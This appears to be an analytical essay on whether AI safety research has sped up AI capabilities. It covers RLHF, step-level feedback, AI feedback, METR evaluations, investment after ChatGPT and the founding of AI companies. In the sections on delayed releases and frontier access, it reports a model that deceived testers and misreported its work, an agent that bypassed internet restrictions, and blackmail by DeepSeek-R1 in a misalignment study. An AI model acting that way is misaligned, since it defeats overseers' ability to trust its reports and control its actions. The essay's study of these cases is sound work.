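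In *Features as Rewards* (2026), Goodfire, a company that sells interpretability tools, used signs of uncertainty read from inside Gemma 3 12B, a small open model from Google, as the reward in reinforcement learning. The model learned to correct or withdraw claims that it was probably making up. Goodfire reported that the model became 58 per cent less likely to make things up, while its results on standard benchmarks stayed about the same.

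This is a safety gain with no measurable side effect by Hendrycks's definition, although Christiano would point out that a model that invents fewer facts is much easier to sell. The method could matter more in future, because reinforcement learning needs a score for each answer and many tasks have no program that can supply one. If a model's internal activity reveals which answers are good, developers could train on tasks that are now out of reach. One experiment on a small model, run by a company with an interest in the result, is weak evidence that this will work.

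### Feedback on each step of the reasoning

Some safety researchers want to reward AI systems for good reasoning instead of good results. A system that learns only from results may find methods that its overseers would reject if they understood them. If people judge each step, the system is less likely to learn such methods.

*Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023) was OpenAI's best-known test of the idea. People marked about 800,000 steps in solutions to mathematics problems, and OpenAI used these marks to train a model that could pick a correct solution from many attempts on 78 per cent of a sample of competition problems. The researchers noted that safer methods usually reduce performance somewhat, whereas theirs improved it, and called this a negative alignment tax.

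The paper presented better mathematics as its immediate goal and safety as an additional advantage, so it's debatable whether the capability gain was incidental. *Safetywashing* cites this kind of work when it complains that "scalable oversight", originally the problem of supervising AI systems that outperform their supervisors, increasingly means improving mathematical performance. Benchmark results lend the complaint some support, since scores on GPQA and QuALITY, which researchers use for oversight experiments, both correlate highly with capability.

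An earlier DeepMind experiment makes the gain look less important. In 2022 Jonathan Uesato and colleagues compared feedback on steps with feedback on final answers, using primary-school mathematics problems. Feedback on final answers alone led to about as many correct answers as feedback on steps, and needed less labelling. Feedback on steps, or from a model trained to imitate it, mattered mainly for making the reasoning sound.

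DeepSeek later showed with R1 that a reasoning model can be trained without step-by-step feedback. OpenAI has not published whether it used labels for individual steps to train o1. Its credits for o1 list Hunter Lightman, Karl Cobbe and others who wrote *Let's Verify Step by Step* among the foundational contributors, and they may have applied what they had learned. The study's sample of 500 test problems became a standard benchmark, and DeepSeek reported R1's score on it.

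Judging the reasoning returned in another form with DeepSeekMath-V2, released in November 2025. DeepSeek trained one model to find errors in whole proofs and used its judgments to reward another model for writing better ones. A correct final answer is not enough in these problems, because the proof itself has to be sound. DeepSeek also used this reward method for a version of V3.2, its main model at the time. The idea resembles the safety proposal, but DeepSeek's aim was better mathematics. People who want sound proofs have an obvious reason to check the steps, and could well have arrived at the method without research on AI oversight.

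### Feedback from AI instead of people

In December 2022 Yuntao Bai and colleagues at Anthropic published *Constitutional AI*, which replaced some of the human judgements in RLHF with judgements by a model. The model answered a harmful request, criticised its answer using a principle from a short list the researchers had written, and rewrote it. After fine-tuning on the rewritten answers, the model produced pairs of answers, and a model chose the one in each pair that better fitted a principle. The researchers then trained a reward model on those choices, as in ordinary RLHF.

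People who compared the results found the new model less harmful than Anthropic's earlier RLHF models and about as helpful. It was also less evasive, because it explained its objections where the earlier models often declined to answer. The experiment was about harmlessness, and people still supplied the judgements of helpfulness, so it gives no direct evidence of a gain in general capability. Anthropic later used the method to train Claude.

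The larger effect may have been on cost. Lambert estimates that one human comparison costs a dollar or more, sometimes over ten, and an AI comparison less than a cent. A Google team found in 2023 that AI feedback works nearly as well as human feedback for summarising. People preferred summaries from a model trained with AI feedback to those from a supervised model 71 per cent of the time, compared with 73 per cent for human feedback. The saving made a new kind of training possible for universities and small companies that could not afford human data on OpenAI's scale.

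Companies have also extended AI feedback well beyond harmlessness. When the Chinese company Moonshot AI trained Kimi K2 in 2025, the model judged its own answers to open-ended requests against written criteria. This let Moonshot use reinforcement learning for tasks such as writing, where no program can check the answer. If such training improves models a great deal, AI feedback could end up contributing more to capability than *Constitutional AI* suggests.

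How much of that to credit to safety research depends on how much longer others would have taken to do the same. Every company that paid people to rate answers had a reason to try using a model instead once models were good enough. In the same month as Anthropic's paper, a group led from the University of Washington published Self-Instruct, in which GPT-3 wrote its own training examples. Self-Instruct used the model's output differently, but it also aimed to replace expensive human work, and it came from ordinary language research. It seems unlikely that others would have taken more than a year longer.

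### Evaluations as targets

Evaluations could speed up AI progress even without contributing any methods. Developers, customers and investors use them to see which systems are ahead, and people tend to improve what they measure. Safety researchers have made several of the field's best-known tests. Hendrycks led the work on MMLU and on MATH, a set of competition problems, and *Safetywashing* used both in its capability score. GPQA was meant to be difficult enough for oversight experiments, but developers soon adopted it as a standard test of scientific ability.

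The current argument is mostly about METR, a non-profit that measures dangerous capabilities. It was founded by Beth Barnes, who had replied to Christiano in his 2021 thread. METR estimates each model's time horizon, which is how long a person would need for tasks that the model completes 50% of the time. The graph of these estimates is now one of the most familiar charts of AI progress.

In 2026 someone who had made one of METR's test tasks published *measuring is not enough anymore*, which claims that METR's work is "both predicting and causing" the growth of capabilities. The essay compares METR's graph to Moore's law, the forecast that the number of transistors on a chip would keep doubling. Chip companies expected their competitors to keep up with the forecast, so they invested enough to keep up themselves. By this argument, METR's graph could speed up AI even if no company trained on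 METR's tasks, though the essay's author believes some companies do aim for higher scores. The author thinks the work increases existential risk overall but is unsure.

Some evidence suggests that developers work on the same kinds of task as METR. In *How to game the METR plot*, shash42 (2025) looked up the METR tasks that take people between an hour and a half and three and a half hours. Most were cybersecurity contests or machine-learning engineering, and OpenAI had said publicly that it was improving its Codex models at both. But shash42 adds that companies probably have other reasons to do this, since AI that can write software is valuable regardless of the METR plot.

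An employee of a leading AI company said much the same in an online discussion. He wrote that outsiders exaggerate how much the companies care about benchmarks, since ordinary users choosing between chatbots have never heard of them. He said his company did care about long tasks and AI research tasks, but not because of METR's benchmark. He had an interest in saying so, but companies can make money from such work, which is consistent with his explanation.

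METR's measurements are also too rough to guide much engineering. In January, METR (2026) estimated the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 at 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to over 20 hours. A test this imprecise would not help a developer choose between two training methods that differ by 10 per cent. The figure may still influence a board of directors, so any effect on capabilities probably comes through competition and investment.

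METR first published the graph in March 2025, using models going back to 2019, so the graph cannot have driven the first six years of the trend. The comparison with Moore's law is also weaker than it looks, because chip companies used that forecast to coordinate with suppliers years ahead, whereas AI companies already had their own estimates of the gains from larger models. To show that the graph sped up progress, a critic would need to find that, after publication, progress accelerated more on the kinds of task METR measures than on similar tasks nobody was tracking.

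Another critic, who thought Barnes underestimates METR's contribution to acceleration, proposed a different mechanism. He argued that people who think seriously about advanced AI speed it up by describing what comes next, which gives others a plan to follow. This is hard to test, because a forecast can come true whether or not anyone used it as a plan.

According to *The AI Progress Chart Everyone Is Misreading*, Barnes does the work because she thinks the world does not understand what is happening with AI and should. Christiano made a similar case in 2023, when METR was still part of his Alignment Research Center. He accepted, and Barnes does not deny, that publishing what models can do might increase investment, but he thought it reduced the danger overall.

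### The evidence for each kind of research

| Research | Documented | Plausible | Unsupported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | H3's designers tested for a skill that Anthropic had studied in Transformers, and Mamba built on H3 | Signals from inside a model become a useful reward for tasks that no program can check | Interpretability has already produced a large capability gain in a leading model |
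| Feedback on reasoning steps | OpenAI's step labels helped it select correct solutions to mathematics problems | The experience helped OpenAI's staff to build o1 | Reasoning models needed step labels |
| Feedback from AI | AI comparisons cost far less than human ones and worked nearly as well for summarising | *Constitutional AI* brought forward reinforcement learning on open-ended tasks by some months | Companies would have gone on relying on human raters for years |
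| Evaluations | Developers use tests made by safety researchers, such as GPQA, to report capability | METR's graph adds to competition between companies | METR's graph caused a measurable part of the trend it records |

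## Investment, deployment and the founding of AI companies

Safety researchers can speed up AI by helping a product attract investment or by fixing a fault that delays its release, even if their work gives capabilities researchers no useful ideas. Some of the people who worried most about AI later founded companies that now build the most capable systems.

### The $10 billion attributed to ChatGPT

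In his reply to Christiano's January 2023 essay, Habryka guessed that ChatGPT alone was equivalent to about $10 billion of extra investment in capabilities research. He thought ChatGPT had started an arms race between Google and Microsoft and raised OpenAI's valuation. He credited RLHF with at least half of this.

Christiano thought the figure was unreasonable. He thought that even without ChatGPT, the public would soon have noticed the progress it had missed, probably when GPT-4 came out. He suggested asking how much investment ChatGPT had brought forward, and by how long. GPT-4 came out three and a half months after ChatGPT. If ChatGPT raised investment by $10 billion a year, and GPT-4 would have raised it by the same amount anyway, ChatGPT contributed only the extra investment from those months, about $2.9 billion.

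He also doubted that ChatGPT's reception had added $10 billion to OpenAI's valuation, let alone brought the company that much investment. Habryka replied that he meant investment in AI as a whole, most of it probably inside Google and across the wider industry.

Christiano then asked how much he thought the world would invest in AI in 2023. Habryka guessed $200 billion to $500 billion, with about $100 billion going to start-ups and other new organisations and the rest spent inside large companies. He thought the total could easily differ by half from one year to the next, and that about half of this variation, or $50 billion to $125 billion, depended on which products took off. For ChatGPT to account for $10 billion, it would have to be responsible for 8 to 20 per cent of that amount. This seemed about right to him for the biggest AI product in years, and even 40 per cent would not have seemed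 crazy.

$10 billion is an increase of 2 to 5 per cent on Habryka's total. Christiano had been thinking of a much narrower kind of investment, and said he was probably happy to agree with the claim in this form.

Another commenter thought Habryka's total was too high. If four big technology companies each invested $50 billion in a year, spending two dollars on equipment for every dollar on salaries, each would need about 55,000 people earning $300,000. The commenter guessed that the major companies invested $50 billion combined. With Habryka's $100 billion for start-ups, the total would be $150 billion, and $10 billion would be nearly 7 per cent of it. But a smaller total leaves less variation for products to explain, so ChatGPT would need to account for more than a quarter of that variation.

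### Adding up the credit

Christiano had another objection, which applies to most claims of this kind. He listed other influences on AI investment, including the existence of OpenAI, decisions by Google's leaders, Microsoft's willingness to invest, the surprising effectiveness of Transformers and the original release of GPT-3. He argued that if each gets as much credit as Habryka gave ChatGPT, the total will far exceed the variation there is to explain.

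He later corrected part of this argument in Habryka's favour. When causes are independent, their variances add up, but the sizes of their effects do not. Suppose 100 independent events each push a year's investment up or down by $10 billion. The typical size of the total change, in billions of dollars, is

$$\sqrt{100 \times 10^2} = 100$$

Habryka's $10 billion is compatible with 99 other effects of the same size. The 100 effects would add up to $1,000 billion if they all pushed investment in the same direction, but some raise it and others lower it. They therefore largely cancel out, and investment typically ends up only $100 billion above or below its average.

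The correction doesn't help when one cause depends on another. Without OpenAI there would have been no ChatGPT, so removing either one removes the same $10 billion. Crediting safety researchers separately with the money that followed RLHF, ChatGPT and the founding of OpenAI counts much of it three times.

### Converting money into time

Christiano guessed that a 2 to 5 per cent increase in total investment would bring advanced AI forward by one or two weeks, or by less than a week if the increase lasted only a year. Overall, he estimated that the release of ChatGPT brought advanced AI forward by one to four weeks, while Habryka estimated eight to sixteen.

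A simple calculation, which neither of them made, shows where weeks come from. Suppose investment grows by a fraction $g$ each year and ChatGPT permanently raises it by a fraction $x$. Every later level of investment then arrives sooner by

$$t = \frac{\ln(1+x)}{\ln(1+g)} \text{ years}$$

If investment doubles every year, raising it by 2 to 5 per cent brings it forward by 10 to 26 days. If it grows by 30 per cent a year, the same increase brings it forward by four to ten weeks, because slower growth takes longer to make up the difference. These are upper limits on how much sooner AI progress happens, since progress also depends on ideas and trained people, which more money takes time to produce.

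Habryka's estimate was higher for several reasons. He thought a good part of the money that followed ChatGPT would go directly towards AGI, so each dollar would speed up progress three to five times as much as an average dollar of AI investment. He also gave some weight to the possibility that ChatGPT had made a huge difference to the race between companies, and he expected the first investments to attract more.

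Multiplying Christiano's estimate of one to two weeks by three to five gives three to ten weeks, so a large part of the disagreement comes from this one multiplier. It rests on a guess that money spent on applications speeds up AGI a tenth as much as money spent on AGI research, and Habryka said he was very unsure of that guess. He also said the two estimates were not enormously far apart.

Habryka and Christiano differed more about how many of those weeks to attribute to safety research. By Habryka's estimate, RLHF accounts for four to eight weeks if it deserves half the credit for ChatGPT. If Christiano is right that supervised training would have done nearly as well, RLHF accounts for a few days at most.

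Both also thought that the number of new competitors might matter more than the weeks. Habryka considered Google and Microsoft less careful than the specialist labs, and expected regulation to be harder with both companies committed to AI. Another participant disagreed, arguing that large companies often welcome rules that smaller rivals cannot afford to comply with, and that sudden advances might make the public take the dangers seriously.

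### What investors did next

Habryka raised his estimate of ChatGPT's impact by half after the bank UBS estimated that the chatbot had reached 100 million monthly users in January 2023, two months after launch. OpenAI's later valuation partly supports him. It rose from about $29 billion in early 2023 to more than $80 billion a year later. The increase is far larger than the $10 billion Christiano had doubted, but the release of GPT-4 in between may explain part of it.

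Stanford University's AI Index put private investment in AI companies at about $96 billion in 2023, close to Habryka's guess for start-ups. His figure for large companies is harder to check. Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta spent roughly $150 billion on capital investment that year, but this included warehouses and offices and left out researchers' salaries. The bottom of his range looks more realistic than the top. If so, $10 billion would be about 5 per cent of the total.

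The AI Index also found that total corporate investment in AI, which includes mergers and public share offerings, fell by about a fifth in 2023, while investment in companies making generative AI, which produces text and images, rose about eightfold to $25 billion. So at first ChatGPT may have moved money within AI more than it attracted new money. This fits Habryka's argument that the money went where it would speed up AGI most, but it counts against the claim that ChatGPT added $10 billion to the total.

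Capital spending at the same four companies has since grown much larger, to about $410 billion in 2025 and a planned $725 billion or so for 2026, according to figures compiled by the Financial Times and reported by Tom's Hardware. Nobody can say how much of this they would have spent without ChatGPT. Because spending is growing so quickly, dollars are a misleading measure of how much ChatGPT sped up AI investment. If ChatGPT brought the whole boom forward by three and a half months, as Christiano's remark about GPT-4 implies, it would account for about $90 billion of spending in 2026, but the time gained would still be at most three and a half months.

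### Safety failures that delay a release

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI said it had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October, over safety concerns. According to *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026), the model was more deceptive than its predecessor in internal tests. In some tests it did not accurately disclose what it had done, and it tended to go beyond its authorized tasks without checking back. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said, "For anything regarding safety and alignment, there's a trade-off."

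Alignment researchers who learned how to keep such a model within its instructions would bring its release forward. This is another example of Habryka's bottleneck argument, and it is better evidence than Bing's Sydney because OpenAI itself described the fault and gave it as the reason for the delay.

Safety research can delay a model's release by finding faults, and shorten that delay by fixing them faster. Suppose testing reveals a problem that would take four months to fix with ordinary methods, and alignment research cuts this to one month. The release comes three months earlier than it would at a company that tests its models but has only ordinary fixes, and one month later than at a company that does no testing or alignment research. An estimate for safety research as a whole should include both the testing and the fix, so in this example the effect is a one-month delay.

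The example assumes that a company that did no testing would have released the model and kept selling it. That may be wrong for GPT-6.1 Astra. OpenAI planned to use the model in ChatGPT and the programming tool Codex, and meant it to do complicated work with little supervision. Customers would soon have noticed if it misreported its work, and OpenAI would have had to fix the problem whether or not anyone there worried about catastrophe. Testing might have saved time if repairs after release would have taken longer.

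Delaying a release also doesn't necessarily slow progress in capabilities. According to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Shelves Next-Gen ‘GPT-6.1 Astra’ Over Safety Failures*, OpenAI planned to keep the base model and train it further for later versions of GPT-6, so most of the work was not lost. OpenAI loses revenue from the delay, and perhaps some experience with customers, but researchers can keep improving an unreleased model.

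A pause in training is more serious than a shelved release. When OpenAI shelved the release, it had already paused training of its most advanced models because an agent had bypassed internet restrictions and used a public chatbot. The company had introduced monitoring software that was supposed to flag unusual agent behaviour within 15 minutes. If better monitoring lets a developer resume training sooner, the people who build it speed up capabilities more directly than people who train a chatbot to be polite. But the pause must also be counted, and so far its effect is larger and better documented.

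How much one company's delay slows the field depends on its competitors. Anthropic launched Claude Sonnet 5.5 on the day OpenAI announced its decision. If a developer is three months ahead of its nearest rival and delays by six months, a model that capable reaches the market only about three months late. *Pacing the Frontier*, a 2026 statement that Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark reproduced, describes intense competitive pressure on companies and countries not to slow down alone. Fixing problems faster has a similarly limited effect, because a company well behind the leader does not advance the frontier by releasing its model sooner.

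### Research that meets a developer's safety threshold

*When is AI safety research harmful* describes how safety research could make the world less safe by leading to earlier release, even if the research works. Developers do not bear all the losses from a catastrophe, so they will accept more risk than is good for everyone else, but they still won't deploy a system above some level of risk. Research that brings the risk just below that level allows a deployment that would not otherwise have happened.

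Suppose a developer will deploy a system if the chance of catastrophe is below 2 per cent, but would require a chance below 0.1 per cent if it counted everyone's interests. Safety researchers reduce the chance from 3 to 1.5 per cent, so the developer deploys it. The public faces a risk of 1.5 per cent instead of none. If the developer had been willing to deploy at 3 per cent, the same research would have halved the risk.

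The argument therefore depends on the assumption that developers keep to their limits. Anthropic's conduct in May 2025 is a reason to doubt this. The company's policy required a set of safeguards called ASL-3 for models above a certain level of danger. Greenblatt pointed out in *Ryan Greenblatt's Shortform* that Anthropic had relaxed the ASL-3 security standard about a week before announcing that the protections were in place. The standard no longer covered theft of the model by employees with any access to the systems that process its parameters. Anthropic called the change minor, but Greenblatt wasn't sure, because nobody outside the company knew how many employees had such access.

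If a developer can lower its safety standard when it is ready to release, safety research did not remove the obstacle and should not get credit for the earlier date. However, OpenAI gave up a planned launch of GPT-6.1 Astra just before its annual developer conference, which suggests that developers don't always lower their standards. They seem to keep them in some cases and lower them in others, so alignment research probably speeds up some releases. There is no good evidence that the time saved exceeds the delays from testing.

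### Safety-minded people's deliberate work on capabilities

The research behind the decision to build GPT-3, Christiano's main example of deliberate acceleration, came partly from people who worried about safety.

In January 2020 Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and colleagues at OpenAI published *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*. They trained language models of many sizes and found that a model's error in predicting text falls along a smooth curve as computing power increases:

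$$L(C) \approx \left(\frac{C_0}{C}\right)^{0.05}$$

Here $L$ is the error, $C$ is the computing power used for training and $C_0$ is a constant. Ten times as much computing power lowers the error by only about 11 per cent, but the curve held over such a wide range that a company could estimate how good a much larger model would be before paying to train it.

GPT-3 followed in May, with ten times as many parameters as any earlier model of its kind. Dario Amodei was listed last on both papers, which usually indicates the senior researcher. He was also a lead author of *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a well-known 2016 list of research problems. Amodei, Kaplan, McCandlish and Tom Brown, the first author of the GPT-3 paper, then left OpenAI and helped found Anthropic.

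The scaling-law paper comes close to the forecasting research that worried Carey, but it also gave explicit advice on how to divide a training budget, so it is hard to call the capability gain a by-product. The paper wrongly recommended spending most of any extra computing power on a larger model and relatively little on more text. Under the later Chinchilla rule, developers increase model size and the amount of text at about the same rate. Some of the efficiency gain that Gundlach and colleagues attribute to Chinchilla therefore came from correcting OpenAI's mistake, and a full account of the scaling laws' contribution would subtract that part.

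When he broke down the sources of AI investment, even Habryka guessed that the step from GPT-2 to GPT-3 had made a bigger difference than the step from GPT-3.5 to ChatGPT, the product he associated with RLHF. By his estimate, then, deliberate capability work attracted more money than ChatGPT did.

The companies may matter more than any model they built. Sam Altman, Elon Musk and others started OpenAI in 2015 as a non-profit, with the stated aim of ensuring that advanced AI benefits everyone. Open Philanthropy, a charitable funder concerned about AI risks, gave it $30 million in 2017. Anthropic presented itself as a safety company from the start and raised $580 million in 2022. Most of that money came from people connected with effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good.

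*Why I think it's net harmful to do technical safety research* includes the view that alignment ideas and the communities around them played a substantial part in founding DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, and that this had a large effect on how soon advanced AI will arrive. The same passage expresses a preference for a world without any of the three companies, but also considerable uncertainty.

Google, Facebook and several universities had strong AI groups before OpenAI existed, and many of OpenAI's early researchers would have worked at one of them instead. But Google, despite its advantages, did not train a model like GPT-3 before OpenAI did. A small company willing to bet on larger models seems to have made a difference that the same people might not have made inside a larger company.

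### Does founding companies belong in the safety community's account?

In a 2026 online exchange, someone defended safety research with Christiano's 2021 argument about researchers' relative shares of safety and capabilities work. A critic who thought Barnes underestimates METR's effect on progress replied that the argument might have been plausible before OpenAI and Anthropic existed. He estimated that the two companies accounted for a huge proportion of capabilities progress over the past decade, and said both were closely tied to safety researchers.

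The defender accepted much of this about the past but expected the future to be different. When Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of AI, was discussing AGI in 2008, hardly anyone else took it seriously. Safety-minded people were then a small fraction of AI researchers but a large fraction of those who thought AGI was possible, which is why they helped create the companies that set out to build it. Now that many researchers at leading companies expect AGI, persuading one more friend to work on safety should make much less difference. The defender thought Barnes's 2021 reply to Christiano, which had anticipated considerable acceleration, had held up well.

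The critic replied that believing in AGI is not enough. He thought that most machine-learning researchers now discuss it because it has become respectable, and that few think hard about what comes next. He argued that those who do often go on to build what they foresee. His example was Anthropic, which started far behind DeepMind and OpenAI and, by his account, caught up partly because its staff took ideas such as recursive self-improvement (AI that improves AI) more seriously.

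This part of his case was weaker by autumn 2026. *Pacing the Frontier* says the world's leading AI companies believe they could be close to automating AI research. Once the companies plan around an idea, it is hardly the private insight of a small community. Safety-minded people may have thought of it earlier, and may be first with the next such idea, but that would be a reason to watch a few unusual people rather than the whole field.

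The critic's other argument still holds. If safety-minded people founded the companies, any estimate of the side effects of safety work that leaves this out is badly wrong. A third participant agreed that one could count effects this broadly, but insisted on counting benefits the same way. In this participant's view, many people now turned to the safety community for advice because it had worried publicly about AI for years, and this benefit might outweigh the harm from accelerating AI. The participant still thought it quite plausible that efforts to build up the field had done more harm than good overall.

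### Whether safety research needs the most capable models

In *Core Views on AI Safety* (2023), Anthropic explained its founders' work on capabilities by arguing that safety researchers need to study the most advanced systems, which requires an organisation that can build large models and also cares about safety. Altman made a related argument the same year, writing that OpenAI's best safety work had come from its most capable models. If they are right, much of the capability work at these companies was necessary for safety research.

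A 2026 analysis tested this on 521 safety papers and posts published between 2019 and 2025. It used a language model, GPT-5.6 Sol, to score how much each main result depended on the best models available at the time. There was enough information to score 477 of them.

| What the main result needed | All scored work | Most-cited quarter |
|---|---|---|
| No AI model, or only models behind the frontier | 64.4% | 44.8% |
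| Stronger models helped, but weaker ones also showed the result | 32.9% | 47.9% |
| Frontier models were necessary | 2.7% | 7.3% |

Only some safety findings depend on access to frontier models. *Agentic Misalignment* (2025) tested whether AI agents would turn against the organisations using them. It included the leading models of the time, but its finding did not depend on them, because an older open model, DeepSeek-R1, resorted to blackmail in 79 per cent of trials in the main scenario. *Deliberative Alignment* (2024), in which OpenAI trained o1 to reason about safety rules before answering, depended on frontier access because the study did not establish its result with any weaker model.

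The need for frontier models varied by field. Only evaluations typically benefited from stronger models. About 86 per cent of interpretability work and all 43 papers on theory needed either no model or one behind the frontier. Research on controlling untrusted AI had the highest share of results that required frontier models, at 8.9 per cent. Across the whole sample, that share fell from 6.5 per cent in 2023 to 1.9 per cent in 2025.

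The scores are rough, as the language model's labels matched the analyst's on only five of ten papers labelled by hand. The other five differed by one level, and none of these disagreements involved the top category. Even with instructions that encouraged higher scores, the model placed only 5 per cent of a sample of 100 papers in that category. The analysis also could not include unpublished work inside AI companies, where frontier access is likely to matter most. Papers from the leading companies made up 36 per cent of those with a known affiliation but 52 per cent of the most-cited ones. Better models, larger budgets and famous names may each explain part of that difference.

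A more basic limitation is that many models behind the frontier in 2025 had been at or near it a year or two earlier, and safety researchers could use them only because somebody had built them. The analysis is good evidence that most published safety research does not need the newest model, but it does not show that it could have happened if capabilities had stopped at GPT-2.

Safety researchers can study advanced models without building them. Many groups rent access from a developer or download open models. The case for founding Anthropic is therefore strongest for experiments on training methods and unreleased systems, which outsiders usually can't do. Being able to run these experiments is a real benefit, but the study suggests they account for a small part of the published work. A company that builds a better model in order to study it is also still doing deliberate capability work.

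### How the share depends on the boundary

To make the main estimates comparable, the table expresses the time gained as a share of ten years of AI progress. The last row is an illustration, because nobody has measured how far the founders of OpenAI and Anthropic brought forward the boom in large models.

| What one counts | Time gained | Share of ten years |
|---|---|---|
| By-products of typical safety research, on Christiano's assumptions | About 10 days | 0.3% |
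| RLHF's effect on later training methods, if others were three months to a year behind | 5 days to 3.5 months | 0.1–3% |
| Extra investment after ChatGPT | 1 to 16 weeks | 0.2–3% |
| Deliberate work on scale and the founding of companies, if they brought the boom forward by one to two years | 1 to 2 years | 10–20% |

In the third row, safety researchers get credit for everything ChatGPT did, which favours the critics' case. Even so, the first three rows total between three weeks and seven and a half months, or about 0.6 to 6 per cent. The last row could be larger than that total.

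Christiano and the critic in the 2026 exchange could agree on every figure in the table and still give different answers, because they use different measures, both reasonable. Christiano measures the incidental share, which is what safety research produces as a by-product, so he leaves out the last row by definition. The critic measures the effect safety-minded people have had on AI progress, and the last row is the most important part of that effect.

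They would still face a factual question about who belongs to the safety community. Musk and Altman both warned about AI before founding OpenAI, but so have many people who never worked on safety. Amodei did safety research and then led the training of GPT-3. If all his work is credited to the safety community, its contribution is very large. If each project is classified by its purpose, GPT-3 counts as capabilities work and his work on human feedback counts mostly as safety.

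The most useful place to draw the boundary depends on the decision someone has to make. A researcher choosing between two interpretability projects can ignore the last row, because they are not about to found an AI company. That row matters a great deal to a funder of training programmes, because some graduates will take jobs building more capable models. The third participant in the 2026 exchange made a similar distinction, saying that programmes that move people into organisations with strong incentives to build powerful AI would probably do harm, and that those that help others understand what is happening would probably do good.
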